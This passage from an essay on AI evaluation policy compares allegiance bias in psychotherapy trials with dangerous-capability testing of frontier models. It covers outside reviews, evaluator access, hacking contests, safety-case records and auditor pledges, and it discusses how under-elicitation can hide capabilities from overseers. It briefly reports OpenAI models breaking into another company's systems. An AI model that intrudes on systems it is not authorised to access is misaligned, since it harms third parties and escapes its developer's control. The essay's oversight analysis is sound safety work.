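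This should prevent either therapy from being delivered with too little training or commitment. But equal hours don't guarantee equal skill, and each centre has a reputation for one of the therapies. If each centre delivers only the therapy it is known for, a difference in results could be due to the centres rather than the therapies. *Comparative efficacy of the Cognitive Behavioral Analysis System of Psychotherapy*, the protocol for a trial in chronic depression, avoids this problem by offering both treatments at every site, with each therapist delivering only one.

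When the same therapists deliver both treatments, neither treatment gets the more gifted therapists. But the therapists may still be more skilled in one method than the other, and this design can hide that, as the 39 crossed trials showed. Falkenström and colleagues add that therapists may carry techniques from one treatment into the other, which makes the two look more alike. Because unequal skill can widen the gap between treatments and this mixing narrows it, a crossed trial that finds no difference is hard to interpret.

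Opponents can also run a study together. Lilienfeld and Jones recommend that they first agree on the design and on which results would count for or against each side. Their model is a 1986 joint statement by Ray Hyman and Charles Honorton, who disagreed about experiments on telepathy. Such an agreement makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. For instance, a proponent of cognitive therapy would have to say in advance how competent the therapists must be, and could not raise that standard after an unfavorable result.

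There is a little evidence that mixed teams help. Luborsky's team found smaller treatment effects when a study's first two authors differed more in their allegiances, though Lilienfeld and Jones caution that this finding has several possible explanations. They also expect it would be hard to get some opponents even to talk to each other.

Finally, symptom raters can work without knowing which treatment each patient received. In the chronic depression trial, the raters work in a separate location, staff remind patients at every visit not to reveal their treatment, and a second rater scores videotapes of the main interviews. *Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of PSYCHOnlineTHERAPY*, a German trial protocol, goes further by having one university, Ulm, supply the treatment and another, Erlangen-Nuremberg, evaluate it with raters who don't know which group a patient is in. These precautions limit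 biased scoring, but they can't make up for a badly delivered comparator, because the raters would accurately record that its patients did worse.

### The developer elicits and an outsider judges

AI companies can divide the work in a similar way. The developer uses its skill, tools and computing power to get the highest score it can, and outsiders judge whether it tried hard enough and what the score means.

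OpenAI tried part of this in 2025, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise.

METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. It read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It then made 17 recommendations:

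| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

METR counted eight, and OpenAI counted nine. The review had the most effect on elicitation. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten experts. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI trained the model on material more like that test. METR also asked OpenAI to show which of the model's failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

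The outsiders judged only the method, however, and OpenAI left the conclusion about the danger to its own Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical danger but did not reveal them. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the threshold is 50 or 65 can't say whether a score of 58 is safe. METR would like developers to publish thresholds, or at least show them to outside reviewers, before the tests begin. Thresholds disclosed in advance would be equivalent to the rules that Lilienfeld and Jones want opponents to agree on.

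OpenAI also controlled the scope of the review. It wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed its approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Outsiders with the developer's access

The alternative is to give an outside team what the developer's own testers have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, outsiders can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model, including fine-tuning.

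This should reduce the part of outsiders' shortfall that comes from poor access, if they also have enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and even a team that could fine-tune the model might not get far in that time.

Help from the company's staff matters too, because outsiders may not know which tool or setting they are missing. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They describe two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company,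 Hugging Face. These investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

Neither trial tested how well the company elicits dangerous abilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more evaluators, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Unless someone adds capability tests, outsiders could have an employee's access and still never check a score for dangerous abilities.

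Governments could also act as outside testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that an executive order in June envisaged up to 30 days of government access. The order also provides for classified tests, and the Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished the resulting framework in August but did not publish it. The public therefore can't tell how much elicitation the framework calls for.

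Companies object, with some reason, that wider access is a security risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators could also leak ways around a company's safeguards, or take knowledge from one company to a competitor.

Most of this is a reason to control access more tightly, and only some of it is a reason to refuse access. Outsiders can fine-tune a model through an interface without having a copy of its weights. Companies can give them temporary accounts, log what they do and have them read sensitive documents in a guarded room. Such rules are easier to enforce when evaluators work on site, though they may also come across unrelated secrets there. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that a company explain any refused request to the evaluators, which would help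 them tell a real security concern from an excuse.

### Paying people to raise the score

Rewards can motivate effort that a developer may not otherwise make. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried this in March 2025 with a $7,500 prize pool. Teams entered AI agents in a hacking contest with 20 challenges. The organisers had used early tests of their own agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges, but four of the seven agents solved 19.

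A second contest later that month had 62 challenges. The best agent, from another team, solved 20, while the three run by the organisers' group, Palisade Research, solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required working with other machines, which Palisade's software wasn't designed to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, the best recorded score would have been five instead of 20.

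The contest took more than prize money, because one of the teams that solved 19 challenges spent about 500 hours building its agent. Another team got the same score after only 17 hours of work, and a team from a leading AI company also solved 19. Since so many agents came within one challenge of the maximum, the first contest can't show whether experience with a model or long preparation gave anyone an advantage.

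Prizes and publicity did not attract everyone either. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security start-ups, and none accepted, though one they had not invited asked to join. The entrants also brought agents of their own design, so their scores are better evidence of what AI could do than of what any particular model could do. A developer could ask all entrants to use the same model, but it could hardly give thousands of strangers an unreleased version that does not refuse requests. In biology, the winning method might be dangerous. Rewards therefore suit hacking tests on released models best, while more sensitive tests need a small group of vetted, well-paid testers.

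### A written record of the elicitation

A tester can stop too early without anyone noticing, unless there is a record of what the tester tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could provide one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The paper gives a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

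The developer first describes a specific danger, such as a model that helps someone with technical skills but no hacking experience attack critical infrastructure. It then picks tasks to stand in for that attack and decides what score would be worrying. Finally, it runs the tests and argues that the score reflects what the model can do. Each step needs evidence and a list of ways the argument could fail.

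One claim the developer must support is that it did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to document the whole process and give independent reviewers the report and the transcripts of individual runs. To meet the most thorough standard of elicitation, testers should keep improving their prompts, training and software until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little gain.

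That is a usable answer to when a team should stop. In the earlier example, a team stopped after two weeks with a score of 45. Anyone who read the record would see that the score had just risen by 15 points and that the team had no good reason to stop.

Ideas that nobody had won't appear in a record. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, and a thorough record of the wrong tasks would be misleading. They suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks, and setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for attackers with better methods or data.

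Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept, but companies have since tried parts of it. OpenAI showed transcripts to METR in the gpt-oss review, and in 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report and an internal team's draft criticism of it. Other developers promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 25% on having outsiders vet its test procedures, partly because the company would seek their input only "as deemed appropriate". The same company had promised to use fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating its models.

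### Taking the highest valid score

When several teams have tested the same model on the same tasks, a regulator or a company's board can act on the highest valid score, whoever obtained it. A developer that wants a low score then gains nothing by stopping its tests early if another team continues, and a critic who wants a high score has to produce one that others can confirm.

This can matter a lot in hacking tests. Petrov and Volkov report that an early study of a popular set of hacking tasks found a success rate of up to 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another team, which included Petrov and Volkov, reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

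The rule doesn't help if every team falls short. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of dangerous capability tests, leaves open how to estimate an upper limit that would rule out a given level of danger. The highest score should also be revisable after release because, as Shah and colleagues point out, someone may later discover a technique that shows a model was released without sufficient safeguards.

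The rule also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model's true score is 45, the threshold is 50, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. A single test would put the model above the threshold 16% of the time, but at least one of five independent tests would do so 58% of the time. The remedy is to repeat the winning method on new tasks. With four times as many tasks, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5, and the repeat would put this model above the threshold only about 2% of the time. It would put a model with a true score of 55 below the threshold at the same rate.

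Fresh tasks also reveal whether a model had seen the answers during training. Faulty grading needs a separate check, because the same fault could affect the repeat test. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' abilities, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR had asked for more checks on that test, so outside scrutiny can correct scores that are too high as well as too low.

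Like raters in a therapy trial, graders should ideally not know which team or model produced an answer. They should also check low scores as carefully as high ones, so that a developer can't challenge only the alarming results.

### What the outsiders want

Outside assessors have allegiances too. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Those who decline the money still need the company's permission to test its next model before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. If a company falls out with one of them, it may have few replacements.

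Some outsiders would rather find that an AI is dangerous. A security company can advertise that its agent broke into something, and a group that campaigns about AI risks may welcome an alarming score. Petrov and Volkov organised the contests, entered agents in them and concluded that such contests were promising, so they had an interest in a good result. But another team got the best score in the second contest, so that result is hard to attribute to Petrov and Volkov's enthusiasm.

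Governments may care whose models look dangerous. The US plan for AI includes evaluating other countries' models, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Axios reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to reflect that plan. American officials might welcome a high danger score for a Chinese model and a low one for an American model, and Chinese officials might welcome the opposite. A high score from either side can still be informative if a neutral team can reproduce it. A low score from a government testing its own country's models deserves as much caution as one from a developer.

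Since every tester has preferences, it makes sense to use several whose preferences differ. A company could choose one team and its critics could choose another, with the same access and computing budget for both and a threshold agreed in advance. This would resemble the rivalry between expert therapists, except that both teams would work on the same model and try to get the highest score.

### The auditors due by 31 December

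Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets a deadline for part of an accord they signed with President Trump in September.

The accord is mainly a promise about internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Company controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including risks in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee oversees everyone. Neither Mascellino nor Reuters mentions elicitation, or any right for the auditor to test a model.

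An auditor could reasonably argue that a control on capabilities doesn't work if the company's tests miss what its models can do. The audit would then cover elicitation, but the published terms don't require this reading. An auditor who read them more narrowly could confirm that a company ran its hacking tests on schedule and reported the score to the board, without checking whether the testers had stopped while the score was still rising.

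Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

An Illinois law has a similar gap. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the law itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what elicitation needs, because it calls for qualified outsiders to evaluate the models themselves. They are to have "appropriate" access, but the code does not define that term in practice.
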